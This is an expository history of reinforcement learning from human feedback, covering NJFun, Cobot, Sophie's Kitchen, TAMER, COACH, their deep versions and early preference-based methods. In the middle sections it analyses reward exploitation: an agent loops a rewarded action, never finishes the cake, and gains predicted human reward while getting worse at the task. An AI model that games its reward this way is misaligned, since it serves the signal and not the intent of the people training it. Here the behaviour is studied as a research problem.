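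Singh and colleagues also collected human ratings. After every call, NJFun asked the caller to say "good", "so-so" or "bad", and a web survey asked further questions. They did not train the system on these answers, although they note that other measures could have served as the reward. The average rating, on a scale from −1 to 1, went from 0.18 in training to 0.11 in the test, and none of the five opinion measures changed significantly. Training had improved what the programmed reward measured, without a detectable effect on what callers thought of the system. That reward also depended on the researchers knowing what each caller was supposed to want, which they did because they had assigned the tasks. A program serving ordinary callers would not have had this information.

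### How expensive were the labels?

Cobot received ten times as many labels as NJFun, but NJFun's labels had a broader effect. Every NJFun call ended with a reward based on the same definition of success, and all the calls contributed to one small table. Cobot's users gave feedback on only 5 per cent of its actions, and that feedback went into 254 separate functions, so nothing Cobot learned from one user helped it with another.

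Cobot and NJFun were both short of data, although labelling itself took little time. At five seconds per judgement, one person could make 3,171 judgements in about four and a half hours. Cobot took five months because it relied on volunteers who responded when they felt like it, and because it could not speak more often without annoying them. Paid labelling, which later projects used, would have removed both limits, but it would not have revealed what M or S enjoyed in the middle of a conversation, which was what Cobot was meant to learn. In NJFun, a program supplied the labels but people still had to spend time on the conversations, so an agent that deals with people needs their time whatever the source of its reward.

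In 2000, Cobot had a task that needed human judgement and for which no programmed reward existed, so neither a lack of such tasks nor a preference for programmed rewards can explain its modest results. It also had an audience that already liked it, but it could offer that audience only nine kinds of action and could not tell one headline from another.

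## Sophie's Kitchen, 2005–2008: how people use a reward button

Cobot's users gave less feedback as the months passed, and nobody could tell whether they were satisfied or bored. A few years later, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab ran controlled experiments on what people mean when they reward an agent. They built a video game in which a player teaches a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake, and logged every reward. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal wrote in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that earlier systems had treated a person's reward like any other reward from the environment, and they wanted to know whether people use it that way.

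### The cake task

Sophie, the agent, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. The shelf holds flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object, and can hold only one object at a time. To succeed, Sophie has to put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz's doctoral thesis (2006), lists a 28-action sequence that does this. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each.

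The agent used Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm that keeps a table with one value, Q(s,a), for every action a in every state s. After each action, it adds the reward it has just received to 0.75 times the highest value in the table for the new state, and treats the sum as a better estimate of the action's value. It then moves the old entry 30 per cent of the way towards that sum. In symbols, where s′ is the new state,

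Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + 0.3 × (r + 0.75 max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)).

The discount factor of 0.75 makes later rewards count for less. A reward one step away is worth 75 per cent of its size, and a reward two steps away is worth 56 per cent. At the first of the 28 actions, a reward of 1 for the finished cake was worth about 0.0004, so the agent depended on rewards along the way.

Thomaz describes only two programmed rewards, both penalties: −0.04 for each step that leaves the cake unfinished, and −1 for a disaster such as putting the eggs in the oven, which also ends the run. Positive rewards had to come from the player, who could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time by dragging the mouse up or down while the agent kept acting. Players could also click on an object to link a reward to it. The algorithm did not use this information, which Thomaz and colleagues recorded only to learn what people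 were trying to communicate.

### What 18 trainers did

Eighteen people played in the laboratory for as long as they thought necessary, then received between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone. The instructions described rewards as feedback messages and said that players could not tell Sophie what to do. Nobody had taught the players how to train the agent, but they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they weren't complete novices. All but one succeeded in teaching Sophie the task. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some of the analysis covers only the 13 people who completed the whole task.

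Many players rewarded what they wanted the agent to do next. For eight of the 18 players, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object the agent had used last. A stricter test was whether players rewarded the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie, and 15 did so at least once. Such a reward makes no sense as feedback, because no sensible way to make the cake includes putting an empty bowl or tray there. In interviews, many players said they had used object rewards to point to the next object, though others had not understood what these rewards were for.

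This is good evidence that people want to give guidance, but weaker evidence of how often they use a plain reward button to do so. The measurements cover only object rewards, and letting people click on objects may have prompted them to point at things.

Players also gave more praise than punishment. On average, 69.8 per cent of their rewards were positive. The imbalance was already there in the first quarter of training, when the agent still behaved badly, so it did not arise simply because the agent improved and earned more praise, as Thomaz and colleagues had first suspected. They suggest that players wanted to encourage Sophie, or that they gave up on punishment because the agent did not visibly react to it. Knox and Stone report the same bias in other tasks in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Of 46 people who had trained other agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on a simulated car,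 all but one had given more positive reward than negative in total.

Finally, players changed how they gave rewards as they formed an idea of how the learner worked. After reading about Cobot, Thomaz and colleagues expected feedback to decline, but it rose over the first three quarters of training. Players gave 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session, and by the third quarter many were giving about one per action or more. Several said they gave more feedback because they had noticed it was working. Players also discovered that object rewards had no special effect, and many stopped using them.

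The contrast with Cobot suggests that feedback need not decline when trainers have a definite goal, a single session and a payment that depends on the result. It does not show why players stop giving feedback, because the reported trend stops at the third quarter, and players who go quiet because they are satisfied would do so mainly towards the end.

### How an ordinary algorithm misreads them

Suppose the agent has just put the eggs back on the shelf, and the trainer clicks on the bowl and sends +1, meaning "take this next". Q-learning credits the action the agent just finished. If all the values start at zero, the value of putting the eggs back rises to 0.29, which is 30 per cent of the reward minus the step penalty. The value of picking up the bowl, which is what the trainer wanted, stays at zero.

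The bias towards praise can do more damage, because it can make an unfinished task worth more than a finished one. Suppose the batter is in the tray on the table. The trainer gives +1 whenever Sophie picks up the tray, another +1 when the tray goes into the oven, and no reward for anything else. The agent can finish in three steps: pick up the tray, turn to the oven, put the tray in. Including the step penalties and the discount, this is worth

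0.96 − 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.75² × 1 = 1.49.

It can also pick up the tray, put it back on the table and pick it up again, for ever. Each round takes two steps, so this is worth

(0.96 − 0.75 × 0.04) / (1 − 0.75²) = 2.13.

An agent that maximises reward will never bake this cake. The trainer can't break the loop by giving a bigger reward for finishing, because the scale stops at +1. A punishment of −0.4 each time the agent puts the tray back on the table would be enough, but trainers tend to punish sparingly.

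Changes in the trainer's strategy can also distort what the agent learns. Flour and eggs can go into the bowl in either order. Suppose the agent fetches the flour first in three early runs, when the trainer gives few rewards and none for this step. In three later runs it fetches the eggs first, and by then the trainer gives +1 for every sensible action. If later rewards are left out of the calculation, the value for eggs climbs to 0.63 while the value for flour stays just below zero. The agent has learned a preference that the trainer doesn't have. This does no harm here, but a detour rewarded late in training could outrank a good move from an early run in the same way.

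These examples show what can go wrong, but 17 of the 18 players in the kitchen succeeded. A trainer who sees Sophie juggling the tray will probably stop praising her for it. Knox and Stone doubted that trainers could always adapt so well, and they had evidence that endless loops arise from real feedback. They took reward models fitted to the feedback of the 19 people who had trained the simulated car, which has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They then trained new agents on each model with various discount factors. With no discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with a factor of 0.99, 18 did. They watched five of the undiscounted agents and saw all five looping. The agents collected more predicted human reward as they got worse at the task.

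The 19 trainers had originally taught an agent that considered only immediate reward, so they might have rewarded a far-sighted agent differently. Even so, the result helps explain a pattern that Knox and Stone found in earlier work: everyone who had trained agents on human reward, including Thomaz and Breazeal, had discounted future rewards unusually heavily, apparently without anyone remarking on it. Heavy discounting limits the value of a loop, but it also makes distant goals count for less, so the trainer has to reward more of the steps along the way. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, a later article by Knox and Stone, found another remedy for simple tasks. If the agent can keep earning rewards after reaching the goal, it loses less by finishing, and in some cases the problem disappears.

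### A separate channel for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal responded to the first study by giving people a separate way to guide the agent. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006), a second paper whose title begins like the first's, reports the results, and the thesis gives the details. People could now right-click an object to draw a yellow square around it and direct Sophie's attention to it. Before each action, the agent waited 1.5 seconds for this guidance. If it received any, it chose at random among the actions involving that object; otherwise, it used its table as before. Rewards still updated the table in the usual way, but people could no longer give object rewards.

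Thomaz first tested the design by training 20 agents herself on a shortened version of the task, ten with guidance and ten without. She gave every agent one reward after each action, and for the guided agents she also pointed to the right object at every opportunity. She then compared two groups of ordinary players, one that could give both guidance and feedback and one that could give only feedback.

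| Measure | Thomaz, feedback only | Thomaz, with guidance | Reduction, Thomaz | Reduction, ordinary players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs needed | 6.4 | 4.5 | 30% | 49% |
| Actions needed | 151.5 | 92.6 | 39% | 55% |
| Failed runs before first success | 4.2 | 2.3 | 45% | 41% |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 40% | 50% |

For ordinary players, the average number of actions fell from 816 to about 370. Guided agents also spent 72 per cent of their time in states on a reasonably direct route to the cake, compared with 60 per cent for unguided agents. Thomaz reports that the improvements were statistically significant in both tests.

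These figures measure the agent's effort and don't count the guidance messages. Thomaz needed about 152 rewards to train an agent without guidance. With guidance, she gave about 93 rewards plus up to one guidance message per action, so the total may have been as high as 185. Guidance made learning faster, but it did not clearly reduce the number of messages a person had to send.

### Does the mismatch explain the method's small role?

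The guidance study changed two things at once, so it can't cleanly test whether human signals make poor rewards. Players no longer had to use rewards to give guidance, and the agent received new information. Thomaz's results from training agents herself suggest that the extra information accounts for much of the gain. She never used rewards as guidance, so there was no misreading to correct, yet her agents still needed 39 per cent fewer actions. The ordinary players' larger gain of 55 per cent may include some benefit from cleaner rewards, but they trained on a longer task, so the difference between the two figures can't measure that benefit.

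A follow-up experiment on punishment comes closer to a proper test, because it changed how the agent responded to the trainer's signals but not the signals themselves. Thomaz and Breazeal point out in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, an early report on the project, that a punishment in ordinary Q-learning has no visible effect until the agent returns to the same state, which can take a long time. In the experiment, the agent immediately reversed a punished action if it could, for instance by putting down an object it had just picked up. Thomaz reports significant benefits for learning with human trainers. This supports the idea that an agent learns less well when it misreads people, but undoing a mistake also gives the agent an immediate second chance, which would help whatever the trainer had meant.

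Trainers' habits also depend on what they can see. In another version, Sophie looked at each object it was considering before it acted, so many glances meant it was undecided. Trainers then gave less guidance when the agent had few options and more when it had many. Some of the mismatch therefore came from the interface, and designers could reduce it without a better theory of human reward. Other researchers changed the algorithm to model the trainer's approval, and later ones asked trainers to choose the better of two options, which prevented them from encouraging both.

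These experiments do not show that the mismatch kept human feedback marginal. It slowed learning in the kitchen but rarely prevented it. Thomaz and Breazeal also did not train an agent on a complete programmed reward for the same task, so the experiments do not directly measure how much worse human rewards were. A programmed reward would have been easy to write, because the state records where the tray is and what it contains.

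A kitchen of 10,000 states can't show whether interpreting the trainer's rewards better would have been enough for larger problems. People were evidently willing to press the button hundreds of times in one session. At the first study's rate of 0.77 rewards per action, the 816 actions taken without guidance would mean about 630 rewards from each player for a single recipe, far more than most of Cobot's users gave in five months. But players without guidance took the agent through an average of only 124 different states. Because the agent stored what it learned in a table, even perfectly understood rewards would have taught it nothing about the thousands of states it never visited.

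## TAMER and COACH, 2008–2019: learning a model of a trainer's approval

In 2008, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin replaced the kind of table that Sophie used with a function that predicts how much the trainer would approve of any action, even in a situation the agent has never seen. They called the method *TAMER*, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", and tested it on Tetris (Knox and Stone, 2008). Their function was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Nine years later, Stone and other colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a deep network, which allows a fairly direct test of whether weak function approximation had held back learning from human feedback.

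### How TAMER works

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time into a grid ten squares wide and twenty high. A filled row disappears, which is called clearing a line, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. The agent chooses where each piece lands. A trainer watches and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove.

The program describes the board by 22 features, including the height of each column, the differences in height between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes, which are empty squares with a block somewhere above them. It describes a placement by how much it would change each feature. The predicted approval, Ĥ, is a weighted sum of those changes. When the trainer gives feedback h, the program adjusts each weight w by

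w ← w + α (h − Ĥ) Δf,

where Δf is the change in the feature that belongs to that weight and α sets the size of the step. Suppose all weights start at zero, α is 0.1, and the trainer gives −1 to a placement that creates one hole. The weight for holes drops to −0.1, so the program now expects less approval for creating a hole anywhere on any board. The weights of other features that the placement changed move as well, and it takes more presses to sort out which change the trainer disliked.

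For the next piece, the program predicts the trainer's approval of every possible placement and chooses the highest, without considering what might happen afterward. It usually needs no random experiments, because a trainer who dislikes an action can keep punishing it until another has a higher prediction. If the trainer gives no feedback, the weights stay the same, so the program's estimate of a good action doesn't fall when a satisfied trainer goes quiet.

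A Tetris agent places less than one piece a second, so the trainer has time to judge each placement. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, also applied TAMER to the simulated car between two hills, which acts about every 150 milliseconds. The car has already taken another action by the time the trainer reacts, so the program spreads the feedback from each press over several recent actions. Each action's share is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. For the car, Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no share, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

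### Approval as a verdict on an action

An ordinary RL agent adds up all the future reward it expects, while a TAMER agent considers only the approval it expects for its next action. This makes sense if trainers already take the future into account. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a trainer who punishes a checkers move that loses no pieces immediately, because she knows it will lead to trouble. A programmed reward would arrive only at the end of the game, and the algorithm would have to work out which of many moves was responsible. The trainer's disapproval arrives within seconds and concerns a recent move. Fitting a model to this feedback is supervised learning, and Knox and Stone wrote that their algorithm should not count as reinforcement learning in Sutton and Barto's sense.

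Looking only one step ahead also prevents endless loops like the one with Sophie's tray, because the agent doesn't consider praise for later actions. But the trainer then has to approve of every necessary step, even minor ones such as turning towards the oven.

TAMER left other problems unsolved. It applies all feedback to past actions, even when trainers, like Sophie's, are rewarding what they want the agent to do next. Knox and colleagues also conjectured that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, in which case the function TAMER has to learn would keep changing. TAMER's small, continual updates let it follow such changes, but it doesn't model their cause. Researchers tested the conjecture eight years later.

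### Fast learning and a low peak in Tetris

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. Nobody told them which features the program used or how it learned. Each trainer practised on two agents and then trained a third, which provided the published results. By their third game, these agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game without a trainer.

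| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational RL | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method with RL | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The early advantage is large, though the table probably exaggerates it. According to Knox and Stone, policy iteration started from hand-set weights that could already clear about 30 lines, which does not fit well with its score of about zero at game 3. The relational RL program's developers had also rejected a version that cleared about 42 lines by game 3, because it later lost what it had learned. The TAMER average is rough too, since it comes from nine agents playing one game each. In a later round, a single game of 809 lines raised the average by about 90 lines.

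The genetic algorithm's best result is almost 9,000 times TAMER's, a difference far too large to be an accident. Some of the stronger programs also used a weighted sum of much the same features, so hand-coded features alone cannot explain the gap. Knox and Stone suspected that TAMER did worse because it made a small correction after each label, since other programs that learned this way had also done badly at Tetris. They also suggested that a weighted sum might be able to describe an excellent way of playing but not a trainer's approval.

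A shortage of labels does not seem to have caused the low peak. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not make the agent play any better. If they were right, more training would have helped little, and the model or the way it learned was the limit. They may have been wrong, and Knox and Stone did not check by asking anyone to continue for another hundred games.

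How good these results look depends on whether long training does damage or loses money. Knox and Stone had in mind robots that wear out and investment programs that lose real money while they learn, so for them an agent that played tolerably after three games was a clear success. In a simulator, 3,000 games of Tetris used only computing time. Researchers who judged a method by its final score would have seen TAMER as one of the weakest in the table. This could easily have discouraged RL researchers from adopting it, although the results don't show how many reacted this way.

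The same contrast hardly appeared with the simulated car. Knox and Stone compared human-trained agents with Sarsa, a standard RL algorithm that learned from a programmed reward using the same kind of function. They tuned one version of Sarsa to do well within three runs and another to do well within twenty. Agents trained by 19 people consistently beat the three-run version. They beat the twenty-run version for the first five runs and performed about as well afterwards. Human training therefore did not always lead to low peak performance, and the huge difference in Tetris was partly due to the game.

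### COACH: praise for improvement

TAMER assumes that a trainer has a fixed opinion of each action in each situation. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption with a virtual dog. They asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train the dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on green squares. After each step, people gave feedback on a slider from −50, which represented a mild electric shock, to 50, which represented praise and treats.

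The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two runs, one group saw it walk straight across the green squares, another saw it take a detour that avoided them but was longer than necessary, and a third saw it take the best route. In the third and last run, every group saw the detour. The experiment tested how people would rate the first step of that run.

People who had seen the dog behave badly gave this step an average of +9.8, while those who had already seen it take the detour gave −18.3 and those who had seen it take the best route gave −10.8. The same action in the same place earned praise or punishment depending on what the dog had done before. This is stronger evidence than the decline in feedback researchers saw with Cobot, because boredom could lead trainers to give less feedback but would not lead them to punish an action they would otherwise praise.

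MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles what RL researchers call the advantage of an action:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and V(s) is the value of following the policy from state s. Suppose crossing the green is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10. If the dog always crosses the green, V is 0 and the detour has an advantage of +5. If the dog always takes the best route, V is 10, so the detour has an advantage of −5 and the best route has an advantage of 0, which explains why a satisfied trainer stops praising the dog for taking it.

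The experiment fits this formula only in part. A dog that repeats its usual detour is doing no better or worse than its policy, so the advantage is 0, yet people clearly punished it. Their ratings were slightly lower than those from people who had seen the dog do better, though the difference was not statistically significant. People may have compared the dog with the goal they had been given as well as with its earlier behaviour. The results are good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy, but weaker evidence that it measures advantage.

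MacGlashan and colleagues then built an algorithm on the idea, called COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". COACH does not predict approval at all. It uses each piece of feedback f to change the parameters θ of the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The gradient gives the direction that makes the action more likely, so positive feedback raises the action's probability and negative feedback lowers it. An existing theorem about RL guarantees that updates of this form settle on a policy that no small change could improve, provided the feedback really equals the advantage.

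TAMER and COACH respond differently to weak praise. Suppose a trainer has given a robot +10 for staying still and +5 for moving forward. If she gives it only +1 the next time it stays still, TAMER lowers its estimate of the reward for staying. After enough such corrections, the estimate falls below 5 and the robot moves forward. With COACH, any positive feedback makes staying more likely. MacGlashan and colleagues tested a similar case on a real robot, and a single weak reward made TAMER unlearn the behaviour.

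The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera, and it chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers used a Nintendo Wii controller to teach it five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top, such as following the ball or hiding from it. COACH learned each one in under two minutes. TAMER learned three but failed at the two that the trainer had built up from simpler behaviours. For one of these, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then rewarded the whole sequence with a special +4. COACH applied this reward to a long stretch of past actions, which TAMER could not do.

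These tests had a single trainer, who had helped design COACH and used teaching strategies that COACH supports and TAMER does not. They show that a person can teach a real robot quickly, but not that COACH would suit most people better than TAMER. The robot also relied on hand-built features that detected the colours of the two objects, and its policy used a weighted sum of those features. Someone would have had to write a new detector before training it with a blue ball.

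### Deep TAMER: the same feedback, learned from pixels

By 2017, deep RL agents had learned dozens of Atari games from the screen image and the score. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) examined how using a deep network would affect learning from a trainer's live feedback. They chose Atari Bowling, in which the player positions the bowler, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. Leading deep RL agents scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270, even after days of training.

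The program receives the last two screen images, a total of 51,200 pixel values. Training a large network on these from scratch would take far too many labels, so Warnell and colleagues trained most of it without any. They let an agent play at random and used the screens to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses the images into 100 numbers and the other reconstructs the images from them. Accurate reconstruction requires the 100 numbers to capture what varies on the screen. They then froze the compressing network, which has about 76,000 parameters, and used human feedback to train only a small network that takes the 100 numbers and predicts the trainer's approval of each of four actions. This small network has 16 units in each hidden layer and fewer than 2,000 weights.

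Nine people each played two games, practised as trainers for ten minutes, and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. A session produced about 1,000 pieces of feedback. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes and a professional games tester by the end. Six of the nine agents played better than their own trainers. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) reports an average score of around 180 for Deep TAMER, compared with about 150 for a human expert and 70.5 for Double DQN, a deep RL method that learns from the score.

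Another nine people followed the same procedure with the original, linear TAMER, and their agents learned nothing useful. Human feedback of the same kind and duration led to expert play with one model and failure with the other, as the weak-model explanation predicts.

In Bowling, unlike in Tetris, human training led to both a faster start and a higher peak. According to Xiao and colleagues, the reward for knocking down all the pins arrives only at the end of the next turn, which makes it hard for a program to tell which throw earned it. Trainers usually waited for the pins to fall and pressed the button two to four seconds after the throw. Their feedback probably carried much the same information as the score, but it came sooner and was attached to the right actions. A programmer who knew about the delay could have corrected the reward instead, but 15 minutes of human training worked better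 than the existing programmed reward.

### Deep COACH and what else changed

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) made a similar change to COACH in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Their agent could go forward or turn left or right in a square room in the building game Minecraft, which it saw as a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels. They again trained an autoencoder on 10,000 images from random behaviour and then kept it fixed. Feedback trained only the small network on top, which had at most 30 units per hidden layer.

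The agent had to learn two separate tasks, walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge of the room clockwise. The patrol is awkward to specify with a simple programmed reward. An agent that earned points at each corner and lost them for crossing the middle would learn to stand in one corner, unless the reward also depended on the last corner visited. Deep COACH learned both tasks in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. A linear version of COACH sometimes reached the gold block but failed to generalize, and it never learned a regular patrol.

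Neither deep method differed from its linear version in the network alone:

| | Deep and linear TAMER | Deep and linear COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the linear version | Raw pixels | The same autoencoder's 100 features |
| Reuse of old feedback | Deep version only | Deep version only |
| Other changes in the deep version | Fits each recent action separately, not their weighted sum | Keeps the policy close to random; different fitting method |
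| Trainers | Nine per version | The same two researchers |

Linear TAMER had four separate sets of weights for the 51,200 pixel values, so it had to learn about 205,000 weights from around 15 minutes of feedback. Deep TAMER had to learn fewer than 2,000, because the autoencoder had already learned to reduce the pixels to a small set of features. The comparison therefore shows the value of good features at least as much as the value of a deeper model of approval. Both deep methods also stored past feedback and trained on it repeatedly. In Deep TAMER, updates from stored feedback outnumbered those from new feedback by about ten to four. Warnell and colleagues did not test the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

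Linear COACH failed despite receiving the autoencoder's features, which suggests that a weighted sum was too weak even with good inputs. It sometimes got stuck repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change this. Arumugam and colleagues blamed the direct link from many inputs to a few actions. But they had also given Deep COACH an extra term that keeps all actions fairly likely, so that a little feedback is enough to change the agent's behaviour. The original COACH lacks this term, which may partly explain the failure.

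The Minecraft experiment also included Deep TAMER, which used the same network as Deep COACH but interpreted feedback differently. Both learned to reach the gold block reliably. On patrol, Deep TAMER stopped often and in some trials permanently forgot what it had learned, while Deep COACH usually recovered from its lapses. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a 2021 review, suggests that Deep COACH may scale better because it needed much less feedback. This result is tentative because there were only two trainers, both of whom helped design Deep COACH, and three to five trials per task. In this experiment, replacing the linear model made more difference than reinterpreting the feedback.

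All this supports the view that weak function approximation held back learning from human feedback, but it probably explains only part of the delay. The part that people trained was tiny, with fewer hidden units than the backgammon networks of 1992. The new component was a network that learned without labels to turn images into useful features, and Arumugam and colleagues cite work on such networks from 2006 and 2011. Researchers could therefore probably have tried something like Deep TAMER several years before 2017.

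### The trainer has to be there

TAMER, COACH and their deep versions all learn while a trainer watches, which limits them to tasks that an agent can learn in minutes or hours. Knox and colleagues noted that a robot that acts ten times a second needs almost 17 minutes to collect 10,000 samples, however fast its processor is. Deep RL agents often need far more samples. The Bowling agents that learned from the score used 50 to 100 million steps. At the 20 steps a second that Deep TAMER's trainers saw, watching that many steps would take 29 to 58 days without a break.

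No live trainer could watch a full game by the best Tetris programs. Clearing 586,103 lines takes about 1.5 million pieces, so at one piece a second a single game would last 17 days. A TAMER agent's typical game of 66 lines takes about three minutes. A person can easily see that an agent is leaving holes, but can't watch long enough to find out which of two excellent players would last longer.

Live training also forces the task to run at a human pace. Arumugam and colleagues slowed Minecraft to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react. That isn't possible with a real falling object or moving car. Live training slows research too, because every change to the algorithm needs new sessions with people. Warnell and colleagues tested only one game and one alternative setting because, they said, human data was difficult to collect.

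After the trainer leaves, a TAMER agent can keep acting on its model of her approval, but it can't get better by practising. It already takes the action with the highest predicted approval, and without new feedback the predictions stay the same. A far-sighted agent could use the same predictions as rewards and practise alone for millions of steps, discovering sequences of actions that the trainer never saw. But this would bring back the loops that TAMER avoids by looking only one step ahead. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone later studied agents that looked further ahead. MacGlashan and colleagues objected that this approach needed a model of the environment and special treatment of the end of each run.

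The other way to free the trainer from watching live is to record the agent's behaviour and have people judge it later. Xiao and colleagues did this in 2020 with Bowling and a skiing game. Their trainers could watch stored runs in slow motion, skip the rest of a run or say they couldn't tell. The agent learned from both the game's score and predicted human feedback, and averaged 187 at Bowling, about the same as Deep TAMER. Christiano and colleagues had already separated judging from practice in 2017 by training a reward model on selected clips. Warnell and colleagues objected that Christiano's method required a simulator, powerful hardware and some 10 million steps of practice, whereas Deep TAMER ran on an ordinary laptop. At Bowling's pace, a live trainer would have needed 139 hours to watch that much practice.

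## Preference queries in small control tasks, 2011–2016

TAMER and COACH needed a trainer who watched the agent the whole time. In 2011, two groups independently proposed replacing the numeric reward with comparisons, so that an expert only had to say which of two finished runs was better. Their papers appeared in the same volume of conference proceedings, and the field that grew out of them became known as preference-based RL. Several of its methods were designed to learn a whole task from a few dozen comparisons.

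### Two routes to comparisons

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarms of small robots. A designer knows what the swarm should achieve together but not what each robot should do, so she can neither write a reward for one robot nor demonstrate its behavior. She can still tell a better performance from a worse one. Simulation is a poor substitute for real swarms, because the computation it needs grows faster than the number of robots, and because cheap robots differ in ways a simulator doesn't capture.

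*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) built on an existing RL algorithm. In a given situation, the program tries each available action, follows its current policy to the end, and uses the outcomes only to rank the actions. A model learns to predict such rankings in new situations. One test problem, a simulated cancer treatment, shows why a ranking can be easier to supply than a number. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) points out that a patient's death should be avoided at any cost. An infinite penalty breaks standard RL algorithms, and any finite one is arbitrary, but a ranking can place death below every other outcome without assigning it a number.

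Cheng and colleagues did not ask anyone for these rankings, however. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli noted in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012) that the method relied on a known reward and did not interact with an expert.

### How the 2012 method picks a question

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes a method for choosing informative questions to ask an expert. In each round, the agent performs a new behaviour and the expert says whether it beats the best one so far. The program then updates its estimate of what the expert likes and searches for the next behaviour to show.

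The policy is a small neural network, and its weights are a bad basis for predicting preferences. A tiny change in them can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, after which the rest of the run looks completely different. The program therefore records the sensor readings and motor commands at each step, groups similar records into clusters, and uses the fraction of the run that fell into each cluster as a feature. The features aren't coded by hand, although a person sets how fine the clusters are. Like Deep TAMER's autoencoder, the clustering needs no labels.

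The expert's liking for a run, called its utility, is a weighted sum of the features. If u is the list of fractions and w the list of weights, the utility is w·u. The program chooses the smallest weights that put the winner of each comparison at least one point ahead of the loser, and pays a penalty where it can't:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·(winnerᵢ − loserᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here ξᵢ is the shortfall in comparison i, and C, which Akrour and colleagues set to 100, is the price of a shortfall.

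Suppose there are three clusters. The first run spends 60 per cent of its time in cluster A and 40 per cent in B. The second spends 20 per cent in A, 40 in B and 40 in C, and the expert prefers it. The fitted weights are −1.25 for A, 0 for B and 1.25 for C, so the runs score −0.75 and 0.25. After a single answer, the program ranks C above A. This ranking could be wrong, since the expert may have liked the second run for another reason.

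The obvious next step is to look for the policy with the highest estimated utility. But a cluster that no run has visited yet has a weight of zero, so this search gives the agent no reason to discover anything new. Akrour and colleagues instead considered all the weights that fit the answers so far. For a candidate run x, they wanted the average, over those weights, of whichever scores higher, the candidate or the current best:

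EUS(x) = E[max(w·u(x), w·u(best))].

EUS stands for expected utility of selection. Suppose the current best run is worth 5 points, one candidate is certain to be worth 5.5, and another is equally likely to be worth 9 or 2. Both candidates average 5.5. If the program shows the expert the second candidate and the expert rejects it, the program still has the current best run, worth 5. The second candidate's EUS is therefore (9 + 5)/2 = 7, compared with 5.5 for the first, so it is the better one to show.

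Averaging over every possible set of weights would take too long, so Akrour and colleagues used two fits per candidate. The first, w⁺, assumes that the candidate will win, and the second, w⁻, assumes that it will lose. The program then computes

w⁺·u(x) / F(w⁺) + w⁻·u(best) / F(w⁻),

where F is the value of the minimised expression above. An answer that clashes with earlier answers gives a large F, so dividing by F reduces the influence of unlikely answers. In artificial tests with 10 to 100 features, this shortcut picked good questions, but random questions caught up as the number of features grew.

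### Fifteen answers from a program

Akrour and colleagues tested the preference method on two problems. One was the simulated car between two hills that Knox and Stone's trainers had also taught, here with a policy of 37 weights. The other was a version of the cancer problem, in which a policy with 397 weights sets the drug dose each month for a year. They compared the method with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy after about seven rounds on the car problem and two on the cancer problem. The preference method took about 15 comparisons on each to match that result, but it didn't need a demonstration.

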